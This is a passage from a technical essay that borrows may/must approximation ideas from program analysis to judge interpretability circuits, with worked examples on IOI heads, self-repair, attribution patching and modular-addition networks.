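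Suppose a program squares x, and f♯ squares the two ends of x's range and puts the results in order. For the range from 0 to 10, f♯ correctly gives 0 to 100. For the range from −1 to 2, it gives 1 to 4, which omits the value 0 that the program produces when x = 0, so f♯ is unsound. A sound version would set the lower end to 0 whenever the input range includes 0.

Soundness carries over from single steps to whole programs, provided that a wider input range never leads to a narrower output range. A designer can therefore check each operation once and then analyse any program built from those operations. Precision may not carry over. Each step has a best sound version, which gives the smallest description that covers the step's results, but Bruni and colleagues note that running the best versions in sequence need not give the best result for the whole sequence. In the two-neuron network, each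 of the three steps returned the smallest correct range for the ranges it received, but the final range was still twice as long as necessary.

Ranges suit over-approximation much better than under-approximation. In the squares example, the longest range containing only values that y can take is 0 to 1, because 2 is not a square. Must-analyses therefore tend to rely on actual runs, or on groups of runs that follow the same path.

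Bruni and colleagues also describe a logic that combines may-analysis and must-analysis. Its triples require Q to be an under-approximation whose description, α(Q), also covers the whole exact set. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 1 or 999, and the program repeatedly subtracts 1 if the counter is positive or adds 1 if it is below 1,000, stopping at any time. The logic can prove a triple with Q = {0, 2, 1000}. All three values can occur, and every possible result lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The triple proves that the counter never exceeds 1,000 and refutes the claim that it always stays at 100 or above, with 0 and 2 as counterexamples.

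Proving such a triple requires showing that each step loses no precision on the inputs it actually receives. With ranges, this fails for the two-neuron network on [−1, 1] because the final addition loses precision. The outputs 0 and 1 do occur and are the ends of the exact set, but proving this in the logic requires better descriptions or a split into cases.

### Two uses of "must"

The words "may" and "must" are older than incorrectness logic, and different papers appear to give them opposite meanings. In textbooks on data-flow analysis, which compilers use to optimise programs, a "must" fact holds on every path. Wiklicky (2026), in *Data Flow Analysis*, uses the example of available expressions, which a program must already have computed on all paths to a given point, so a compiler can reuse their values. Slides from the University of Maryland contrast this with live variables, a "may"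 analysis in which a variable is live if some path will use its current value. The must-alias analysis described earlier follows the same convention, since it lists pairs of expressions that are always equal. So do Dillig and colleagues, whose example of a must question is whether a program must eventually free a piece of memory.

Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, in *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis*, published in 2010, seem to reverse this. They define may-information as true of all executions and must-information as true of some. In one of their examples, p and q are pointers, variables that hold the location of other data:

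```
*p = 4;
*q = 5;
assert(*p == 4);
```

The program stores 4 where p points, stores 5 where q points and then checks that the first location still holds 4. The check fails exactly when p and q point to the same location. If a may-alias analysis does not list q as a possible alias of p, the check always succeeds. If a must-alias analysis, in Godefroid and colleagues' sense, has found an execution in which p and q point to the same location, the check can fail. A textbook must-alias analysis would not list the pair on that evidence, because the pointers may differ in other executions.

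The conflict disappears if one asks which set the analysis approximates, and from which side.

| Analysis | Set it approximates | Side | What the answer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live variables ("may") | Variables whose value some path will use | Above | No path uses the current value of an unlisted variable |
| Available expressions ("must") | Expressions that every path has computed | Below | Every path has computed each listed expression |
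| May-information in Godefroid and colleagues | States that some execution reaches | Above | No execution reaches a state outside the set |
| Must-information in Godefroid and colleagues | States that some execution reaches | Below | Some execution reaches each state in the set |

In both traditions, "may" marks an over-approximation and "must" an under-approximation. The textbook must-analysis under-approximates the set of facts that hold in every execution, whereas Godefroid and colleagues under-approximate the set of things that happen in at least one. When they describe may-information as "true of all executions", they mean that every execution stays within the bound, though it need not reach every state there.

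Below, may-information and must-information have Godefroid and colleagues' sense.

### Combining the two in SMASH

Godefroid and colleagues built SMASH, a tool that collects both kinds of information about each procedure, a named block of code that other parts of a program can call. Given a program and a condition that should always hold, SMASH checks whether any execution can violate the condition. It breaks this question into smaller ones of the form "can this procedure, started in a state from set A, end in a state from set B?" The answer is yes, no or unknown.

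SMASH stores its answers as two kinds of summary. A not-may summary records that no execution of the procedure leads from A to B. It comes from an over-approximation, and it also settles any later question about subsets of A and B. A must summary records that every state in B is reachable from some state in A, which is the meaning of O'Hearn's triple [A] c [B]. SMASH can use it to answer "yes" to any later question whose starting states include all of A and whose final states include at least one state in B.

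Each kind of summary can help to produce the other. In one example, a procedure `foo` takes two numbers, i and j. If j is positive, it calls a complicated procedure `bar` on i and returns the result plus 1. Otherwise it returns i + 1. The program calls `foo` with i = 0 and fails if the answer is 1. Searching `bar` for a failing path could take a very long time. But if SMASH already has a not-may summary showing that `bar` never returns 0 when i = 0, it can rule out the first branch. It then tries only the second and finds that any j of 0 or less causes the failure. Must-information can also shorten the search for a proof, because once tests have passed through both branches of a procedure, SMASH doesn't have to try to prove that one of them is unreachable.

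Godefroid and colleagues tested SMASH on 69 Windows Vista device drivers, with 342,000 lines of code and 85 properties. This gave 2,301 checks, each limited to 30 minutes. They compared SMASH with DASH, an earler tool that also combines may-information and must-information but stores no summaries.

| | DASH | SMASH |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 2,176 | 2,228 |
| Bugs found | 64 | 64 |
| Checks that ran out of time | 61 | 9 |
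| Total time | 117 hours | 44 hours |

SMASH found no additional bugs, so its 52 additional answers were all proofs. In the remaining nine cases, it could not find the general fact about the program that a proof would have required.

A more detailed test on 16 of the drivers separates the effect of storing summaries at all from the effect of combining both kinds, which the comparison with DASH doesn't do. The reported times for its 303 checks add up to about 55 hours without summaries, 42 hours with only not-may summaries, 29 hours with only must summaries and 8 hours with both. Both kinds also contributed to proofs and to bug findings. On average, 32% of the summaries behind a proof were must summaries, and 36% of those behind a bug were not-may summaries.

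SMASH analysed the drivers together with a model of the operating system instead of the real one. It also ignored pointer arithmetic, treating the location i places after p as p itself. Its proofs could therefore miss errors that depend on pointer arithmetic or on differences between the model and the real operating system, which makes SMASH soundy in the sense Livshits and colleagues later defined.

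### The objection from outcome logic

Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva argue in *Outcome Logic* (2023) that incorrectness logic combines two ideas that should be separate: reachability, the guarantee that a result occurs, and under-approximation, the freedom to leave results out. Incorrectness logic gets both from one requirement, that the program can reach every state in Q, so it cannot express reachability without also allowing under-approximation.

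Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas had already introduced an equivalent of incorrectness logic in 2011, under the name "reverse Hoare logic". Their main example is a procedure that shuffles a list at random. A correct shuffle can produce every ordering of the list and nothing else. If Q is the set of all orderings, the incorrectness triple guarantees that each ordering can occur, but it still allows results that are not orderings, such as a list with an item missing. A Hoare triple with the same Q excludes such results, but it also holds for a procedure that returns the list unchanged every time. As de Vries and Koutavas pointed out, stating the full specification, post(c, P) = Q, requires both triples.

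Outcome logic states the whole specification in one triple, because its conditions describe sets of outcomes instead of single states. The formula A ⊕ B holds for a set of outcomes if the set is the union of two non-empty parts, one whose outcomes all satisfy A and one whose outcomes all satisfy B. Joining all the orderings with ⊕ therefore specifies that each of them occurs and nothing else does. A user who wants to under-approximate can leave outcomes out of the specification by adding "⊕ ⊤", where ⊤ holds for any set of outcomes, including the empty set.

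The distinction also matters for finding bugs. A shuffle can be wrong because it sometimes returns something that isn't an ordering of its input, or because it never returns one of the orderings. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways it can be wrong, and incorrectness logic can express only the first. Proving that the second bug exists requires an over-approximation, because it means showing that something never happens. So the usual pairing of over-approximation with correctness and under-approximation with incorrectness is only a rule of thumb.

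This part of the objection does not undermine the two inclusions, since a Hoare triple can state that an ordering never occurs. A further complaint is that neither inclusion identifies which starting states are enough to trigger a bug. An incorrectness triple guarantees only that each bad final state can be reached from some starting state in P. For example, if a program requests memory and immediately writes to it, the request can fail whatever the starting state, and the write then crashes the program. Developers are more likely to fix a bug like this, which can occur in any context, than one that needs special circumstances. Tools based on incorrectness logic need an additional algorithm to tell the two apart, whereas an outcome triple can state directly that from every starting state in P some execution crashes.

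Ascari, Bruni and colleagues developed a separate logic for such claims, following a suggestion Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung made to O'Hearn at a conference in Lisbon in 2019. The logic under-approximates the set of starting states that can lead to an error, instead of the set of final states. For the program that prints 100 divided by n − 7, the only such starting state is n = 7.

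## Circuits as approximations of what a network uses

An over-approximation or an under-approximation needs an exact set to approximate. For a circuit, a natural choice is the set of components that the network uses for the task, and ablation gives one way to define it. Fix a domain of prompts, a rule for choosing substitute activations and a tolerance ε. Let e(c, x) be the amount by which the logit difference changes, in either direction, when one ablates component c alone on prompt x. The used set is then

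U = {c : e(c, x) > ε for at least one prompt x in the domain}.

Circuit papers don't use the terms "may-circuit" and "must-circuit", but both follow from the inclusions in the previous section:

- A circuit K is a may-circuit if U ⊆ K. Ablating any single component outside K changes the output by at most ε on every prompt, so K rules components out.
- A circuit K is a must-circuit if K ⊆ U. Every component in K has a witness, meaning a prompt on which ablating that component changes the output by more than ε.

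The whole network is always a may-circuit, and the empty circuit is always a must-circuit. Proving that a circuit is a may-circuit takes far more work than proving that it is a must-circuit. Showing that the 26 IOI heads form a must-circuit requires 26 witnesses, but showing that they form a may-circuit requires ablating each of the other 118 heads on every prompt. With roughly 100 million IOI sentences and one substitute per head, that takes about 12 billion runs.

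### Thresholds on average effects

Many methods for finding circuits compute each component's average effect over a set of prompts and keep the components above a threshold. The result is in general neither kind of circuit. Suppose the domain has 100 prompts, the tolerance is 1 and the threshold is 0.5:

| Component | Effect of ablating it | Average | In U? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on every prompt | 0.6 | No | Yes |
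| B | 5 on one prompt, 0 on the other 99 | 0.05 | Yes | No |

The circuit contains A, which has no witness, and omits B, which has one. Real models contain components like B. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports a few that had a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one particular name in the IOI task.

Two thresholds do give a guarantee. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if the threshold is at least ε and the averages are exact, every component above the threshold has a witness and the circuit is a must-circuit. On a domain of N equally weighted prompts, a single effect above ε makes the average of the absolute effects exceed ε/N, so keeping every component above ε/N gives a may-circuit. For 100 million sentences and a tolerance of 1, that threshold is 0.00000001, which would probably keep almost every head. Researchers often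 choose a threshold to get a circuit of a certain size instead, and estimate the averages from samples or gradients.

### Static and dynamic slices

Programmers have a similar pair of tools. Mark Weiser introduced program slicing around 1980 as a way to extract the lines of a program that matter for one variable at one point. Take the value of y that this program prints:

```
1  a = input()
2  b = input()
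3  z = a + b
4  if a > 0:
5      y = b
6  else:
7      y = 2
8  print(y)
```

A static slice keeps every line that might affect that value in some execution. Here it omits only line 3, and the omission is safe whatever the user types. A dynamic slice, which Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced in 1988, covers a single execution. If the user types −1 and 9, the program takes the second branch, and the dynamic slice also omits lines 2 and 5.

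A static slice corresponds to a may-circuit, since it contains everything that could matter. A dynamic slice is only close to a must-circuit, because slicing tools usually follow dependences between lines without checking whether they affect the result. If line 7 were `y = b - b`, the dynamic slice would include line 2, although no value of b could change the result.

Static slicing excludes little of a transformer. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, which every later layer reads, so a slice that follows the connections contains all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The slice leaves out only a few computations, such as those of the last layer at earlier positions, which have no path to the final prediction. Ruling out a head therefore requires evidence about the values the network computes. Most of that evidence comes from ablations on particular prompts, so it is closer to dynamic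 slicing.

### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria that compare sets of components. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(C) the mean logit difference over IOI prompts after mean-ablating every head outside C. C ∖ K means C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Circuit completeness: for every K ⊆ C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small.
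- Minimality: for every component v in C, there exists a set K ⊆ C ∖ {v} such that |F(C ∖ K) − F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Faithfulness is a poor measure of how much a circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which lacks the backup name movers, the negative name movers and several other heads. Its mean logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differs from the model's by 0.46.

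Circuit completeness requires the same agreement after any subset K of the circuit's components is knocked out. Faithfulness is the case K = ∅, so a complete circuit is also faithful. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They tried 10 random subsets, each class of heads, and 10 subsets from a greedy search that built K one component at a time to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, so the circuit would have looked complete without the greedy search, which found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A single subset with a gap of 3.09 refutes completeness at any tolerance below that value.

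Minimality is much easier to establish because it needs only one suitable K for each component. Wang and colleagues found one for every component, usually the rest of its class, and each component changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, a low threshold of about 0.04. The test also measures effects only within the circuit, with everything outside the circuit and often several heads inside it ablated. A head can therefore pass without having any effect when ablated in the intact model.

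Of the three criteria, circuit completeness is therefore closest to a may-claim and minimality to a must-claim. But all three use F, which is an average over prompts, so none of them would detect a missing component that matters on one prompt in a thousand.

### Two heads joined by OR

The used set U has a serious flaw because it can miss redundant components. If either of two heads is enough to supply the right name, ablating only one changes nothing on any prompt, so neither belongs to U. If the model uses no other components, U is empty, and the empty circuit counts as a may-circuit even though ablating both heads destroys the behaviour.

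One way to fix this is to use the set K from the minimality criterion. Let U⁺ contain a component c if, for some prompt and some set K of other components, ablating c when K is already ablated changes the output by more than ε. Both heads now belong to U⁺, because ablating either one changes the output by more than ε once the other has been ablated.

This definition also connects may-circuits to faithfulness. If a circuit contains all of U⁺ and omits m components, its output differs from the model's by at most mε on every prompt. This is because ablating the omitted components one at a time changes the output by at most ε at each step, whichever components are already gone. A may-circuit for the original U has no such bound, as the empty circuit shows.

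The repair takes a lot of computation because, for each head in GPT-2 small, K can be any of 2¹⁴³ sets. U⁺ may also be too inclusive to be very useful, since it includes components that matter only after so much damage that the model hardly resembles the original.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in a circuit by how they combine. In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the output only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The table gives the ideal state of the receiving component for two inputs, followed by its measured effect on GPT-2 small's output, in KL divergence:

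| Input 1 | Input 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.28) | 2 (0.65) |
| Intact | Ablated | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.27) | 1 (0.32) |
| Ablated | Intact | 0 (0.04) | 1 (0.27) | 1 (0.36) |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) |

The measurements match the ideal gates closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections into gates by how they responded to interventions, so some of the agreement comes from the sorting.

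Noising and denoising are the two directions of patching described earlier. Noising corrupts one input at a time in a normal run (the top row), so it misses OR gates. Denoising restores one input at a time in a corrupted run (the bottom row), so it misses AND gates. Both detect ADDER gates.

How much a method misses also depends on how it searches. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay intact, so with noising it finds neither input of an OR gate. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) searches greedily. It corrupts the first input and, because the output doesn't change, leaves that input corrupted. Corrupting the second input then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful, but it omits an input that the network uses just as much. It is also not a must-circuit for U, because corrupting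 only the input it keeps would not change the intact model's output. The order of the search determines which input is kept, which is one reason repeated searches disagree.

Chen and colleagues run noising and denoising in parallel and add the two effects. Their version of ACDC removes a connection only if the sum is below the threshold. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, many ADDER connections appear in only one search and get the wrong label. The combined search takes at most twice as long as the original ACDC.

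To measure the gain, they removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and tested the rest of the model on the IOI task. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model needs. Edge Pruning, the third method in the table, uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep.

| Method | Connections removed | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
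| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

EAP improves the most, as expected, because it is the method that misses OR gates entirely. Denoising alone achieves most of the improvement, but its circuits are much less faithful than those from noising, while the combined circuits are about as faithful.

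The removal test and Wang and colleagues' circuit completeness are different criteria, though they share a name. Removing one input of an AND gate disables the whole gate, so a circuit can get a perfect score on the removal test while omitting the gate's other inputs. Chen and colleagues prefer the removal test because it needs one measurement instead of a sample of subsets. With five sampled subsets, Wang and colleagues' score for ACDC circuits was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

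Using both directions still doesn't find everything. If a behaviour requires head D and at least one of heads A and B, corrupting A in a normal run has no effect because B is intact, and restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect because D is still corrupted. The same is true of B, so testing one component at a time misses both heads in both directions. An XOR gate, which is active when exactly one input is active, causes a different error. Changing one input alters the result from either starting point, so the method would label the gate an ADDER, even though ablating both inputs leaves the result unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify XOR gates.

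### Self-repair

The two inputs to an OR gate are redundant even before either is ablated. Networks can also compensate after damage. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. As a result, two natural measures of a layer's importance gave different results: its direct contribution to the logits and the change in output when it is ablated.

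Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training text. For the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, they compared the loss of that effect under ablation with the total change in the output. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, so ablation tends to understate the importance of these heads without hiding it completely.

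In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a backup can be impossible to find from the intact model. They constructed a model with two components that have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone. Any score based on the intact model therefore gives both the same value, but removing a set of other components makes one of the two important and leaves the other irrelevant.

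To fix this, Gong and colleagues measure each component's ablation effect twice, with S present and with S removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This amounts to testing membership of U⁺ for a single choice of K. When S was the three name movers of GPT-2 small, the ranking put a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

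They also measured the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the model after removing the name movers from both. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without its backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30. But this tests completeness for only one subset K, and the researcher has to know beforehand which heads to remove.

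Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from backups that oppose the main component all the time, not from a response to damage. On this account, ablation only removes the signal that the backups were opposing. They tested this by gradually varying the strength of the main component's signal, from its normal value to the value it takes on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. The backups' contribution mostly followed a straight line, whereas it would have stayed flat and then jumped if they switched on only after a failure. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream parts had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the main component's signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

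This does not contradict Gong and colleagues, who proved only that a perfectly dormant backup can exist. Their own measurements suggest that GPT-2's backups are not perfectly dormant, since together the backups contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 after it. If most backups are like this, ablating them one at a time can reveal some of them, provided the tolerance is low enough. This method would still miss a backup whose response to the main component happens to cancel the rest of its contribution in a normal run.

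### Bounding what a search has missed

In large models, even ablating every activation one at a time takes too much computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one takes a separate forward pass. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effects of these patches instead. Let a be the activation on the normal prompt, a′ its value on the reference prompt and g the gradient of the output measure with respect to a. The estimated effect is g · (a′ − a). Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every activation.

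A researcher can check the largest estimates by patching and so discard false positives. False negatives are the real difficulty, and Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes:

- An attention head may already put nearly all its weight on one token. The gradient there is almost zero, although the full change from a to a′ would move the attention elsewhere.
- A component's direct effect and its effect through later layers may nearly cancel. If they are 10 and −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the indirect effect by 11% gives a total of about 0.

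The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly before using gradients for the rest of the network. It also repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through each layer in turn, which reduces the cancellations.

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical test for those outside the top estimates. They patch random subsets of components and, for each remaining component, compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. They then find the smallest threshold θ at which they can reject, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more. The result is a may-claim with a stated probability of error, such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". Few other circuit methods offer anything similar.

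The bound has three limits. It applies to average effects, so it doesn't cover a component that matters on only one of many prompts. It assumes that the measured differences are roughly normally distributed. It also assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, which is false for redundant components. Suppose two heads joined by OR have a combined effect E, and each subset includes each component with probability p. The comparison gives each head an effect of pE, because patching one matters only when the subset also contains the other. If p is small, both measured effects can fall below θ.

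Later work has mostly tried to make the estimates more accurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that AtP*'s repairs are too local, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. When this term is about as large as the original estimate, the error may be too, so the ratio of the two also serves as a warning. Their best variant reduced errors by up to 82% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They also derive a limit on the remaining error, but it depends on a smoothness constant that they could only estimate. With those estimates, the limit held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is not a guarantee.

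Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that many errors on a prompt are in the same direction. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and correct all the other estimates by that amount. This reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For averages over many prompts of a factual recall task, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error. They caution that accurate effects for single components don't make a circuit faithful when one ablates many components together. Greater accuracy also doesn't help with two heads joined by OR, because their individual effects really are zero.

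### Ablated runs and real executions

A must-analysis of a program rests on executions that happen, but a network never enters the state produced by ablation on any prompt. One can therefore object that ablation provides no must-information about what the network does.

The objection applies to every common form of ablation, though not equally. Zero ablation and mean ablation can insert values that the component never produces, and Kramár and colleagues exclude both from their definition of effects. Ahmad and colleagues found that even mean ablation, which is neutral on average, can push individual prompts far outside the natural range when the two matched prompts differ little. Resampling inserts only real values, but it combines them with activations from another prompt. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the model for every set of outside activations that the network can reach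 on a continuous region of inputs, but they too combine those activations with a circuit running on a different input.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), shows the problem. Running it at x = 1 and resampling the second neuron from x = −1 makes both neurons output 1, so the network outputs 2. No input produces this pair of activations, which interval analysis also failed to exclude, so the ablated run is not evidence that the network can output 2.

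The usual reply is that causal claims are about interventions. The claim that the network uses the second neuron means that the output would change if the neuron's value were different. The ablated run, which is a real execution of a modified network, tests this. U is defined in terms of ablation, so a single ablated run with a large enough effect proves that a component belongs to U.

The reply is correct about U, but it makes every claim about U depend on what replaces a component's output. Suppose a head outputs the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it. Zero ablation changes the network's output, so the head belongs to U. Resampling replaces the vector with an identical copy, so the head doesn't belong to U. Both results are correct, because zero ablation shows that the network needs the head, while resampling shows that the head carries no information about the prompt.

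The reply also doesn't cover claims about what a component does in normal runs. The backup heads copy names after an ablation, but that isn't evidence that they do so in the unmodified model. To find out, Wang and colleagues had to examine the eight heads there. Only four behaved much like name movers, while two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the repeated name.

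Unreachable states are a bigger problem for must-claims than for may-claims. They can supply a false witness for a must-claim, which adds a component to the circuit that makes no difference to any real run. A may-claim that covers both unreachable and natural states is harder to satisfy, but it still holds for the natural ones. If no substitution in a large set changes the output by more than ε, then none of the realistic substitutions in that set does either.

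## Existence claims and universal claims in published work

An existence claim is true if at least one input, circuit or model has some property, so one example, called a witness, proves it. A universal claim is true if every input, circuit or model in a stated class has the property, so one counterexample refutes it. Must-information supports existence claims and may-information supports universal ones. Most published claims about circuits are hard to sort this way because they combine several quantifiers and leave some unstated.

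### Four hidden quantifiers

"These heads do the task" leaves four questions open:

- Inputs: do the heads do the task on one prompt, on average over a domain, or on every prompt in it?
- Circuits or components: are they one circuit that does the task, or the only one?
- Interventions: does the circuit match the model under one way of ablating everything else, or under every way in some class?
- Trained models: does the claim cover one network, or every network of some kind?

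The claim that a circuit matches the model can be true for one ablation method without being true for every method. For example, the 26 IOI heads match GPT-2 small well under mean ablation but much less well under resampling. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats such measurement choices as part of the evidence, since patching results can change with both the corruption procedure and the metric.

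Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a search for circuits shows only that some set of components affects the behaviour, whereas "the mechanism" implies that there is only one. Writing "the circuit" instead of "a circuit" likewise adds a universal claim to the existence claim, namely that every other circuit passing the same test is equivalent to the first. The claim is about equivalence because adding a head that has no effect produces a different circuit that works just as well, so without a rule for which differences to ignore, almost no circuit is unique.

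The table below classifies six well-known claims by the evidence behind them, except in the fifth row, which states a general hypothesis.

| Claim | Inputs | Circuits or components | Interventions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads do the IOI task | Average over template prompts | At least one circuit | Mean ablation | GPT-2 small |
| Head 10.7 mainly suppresses copying | Average over web text | Most of one head's effect | One kind of ablation | GPT-2 small |
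| Induction heads drive most in-context learning | Average over text | Most of the effect | Removing heads, in small models only | 34 tested, large transformers in general claimed |
| A network adds modulo 113 using sines and cosines | All 12,769 can be checked | One algorithm | Several ablations | One studied in detail |
| Networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm | Depends on the task | One algorithm, up to equivalence | Depends on the study | Every network in a class |
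| Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes | At least one poem | At least one mechanism | Chosen features and strengths | One |

### Heads in GPT-2 small and larger models

Wang and colleagues described "a circuit" in the subtitle of their IOI paper, and their tests support that existence claim. Their results also rule out calling it "the circuit" if faithfulness is the only criterion, because the naive circuit of 13 heads matched the model's average even more closely than the full circuit of 26 heads. Later work, described above, found prompts on which the full circuit differs widely from the model.

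In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of those heads on much more varied text. The head, 10.7, is a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. They described this as the head's main role across the whole training distribution. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect. This supports "main role" as a claim about an average, but doesn't show that the head suppresses copying on every prompt or that the remaining 23% is one other function. The account fits the later finding by Ahmad and colleagues that most of the IOI heads they could test oppose the main signal even in the undamaged model.

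An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. After "Aunt Sally … Aunt", for example, it raises the logit of "Sally". In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most of it in large transformers. They studied 34 models. For small models without MLPs, they had causal evidence from removing heads. For larger models they had correlations, such as induction heads forming at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. They called the evidence for the general hypothesis preliminary and indirect.

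The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that models of many sizes contain induction heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists induction heads among the best candidates for a component that generalises, because they appear in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths, and develop similarly during training. The second claim, that induction heads drive most in-context learning, is in dispute. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models and found that learning from a few worked examples depends mainly on a different kind of head, especially in larger models. But Olsson and colleagues measured how much predictions improve over a long text, not accuracy on tasks with examples, so this finding does not directly refute their claim.

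### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can test it on all of them.

On their account, the network places each number a on several circles, as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k differs from circle to circle. It then multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

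cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a + b).

The logit of each candidate answer c grows with cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. People call this the clock algorithm because it adds numbers the way one adds hours on a clock.

A universal claim about this network's inputs, such as "the formula's top answer matches the network's on every input", takes 12,769 forward passes to settle. Resampling from every other input takes 12,769², or about 163 million, runs, which is still feasible because the network is very small. A claim about every set of neurons can't be tested exhaustively, because the 512 neurons in the network's MLP give 2⁵¹² sets to ablate. No number of runs on one network can settle a claim about all networks trained on the task.

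Nanda and colleagues had compared each step of the explanation with the matching part of the network and had replaced parts one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues pointed out that this did not test the steps in sequence, with each step receiving the previous step's output instead of the network's own activations. If each of three steps is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, the sequence can be wrong on up to 6%. Palumbo and colleagues added the missing tests and reported that the explanation passed, although they stated the result as a probability over a distribution of inputs.

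Other networks solve the same task in a different way. Ziqian Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network's design or its starting weights can lead it to an algorithm that averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies at the correct angle or directly opposite it, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The logit of c then grows with

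|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. The pairs (10, 10) and (38, 95) both have the answer 20 modulo 113. With k = 1, a clock network gives the two pairs the same logits. In a pizza network, the factor is 1 for the first pair and about 0.014 for the second, so the signal almost disappears and the network has to rely on its other circles.

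A single network that uses the pizza algorithm refutes the claim that every network that learns modular addition uses the clock algorithm. It counts against the broader hypothesis that networks share one algorithm only if clock and pizza count as different algorithms under that hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a single more abstract procedure. Hu and colleagues see a similar pattern in language models, where the algorithm a circuit carries out has stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out have changed. A coarser definition of "the same algorithm" makes a universal claim easier to defend but less informative about any particular network.

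### Attribution graphs

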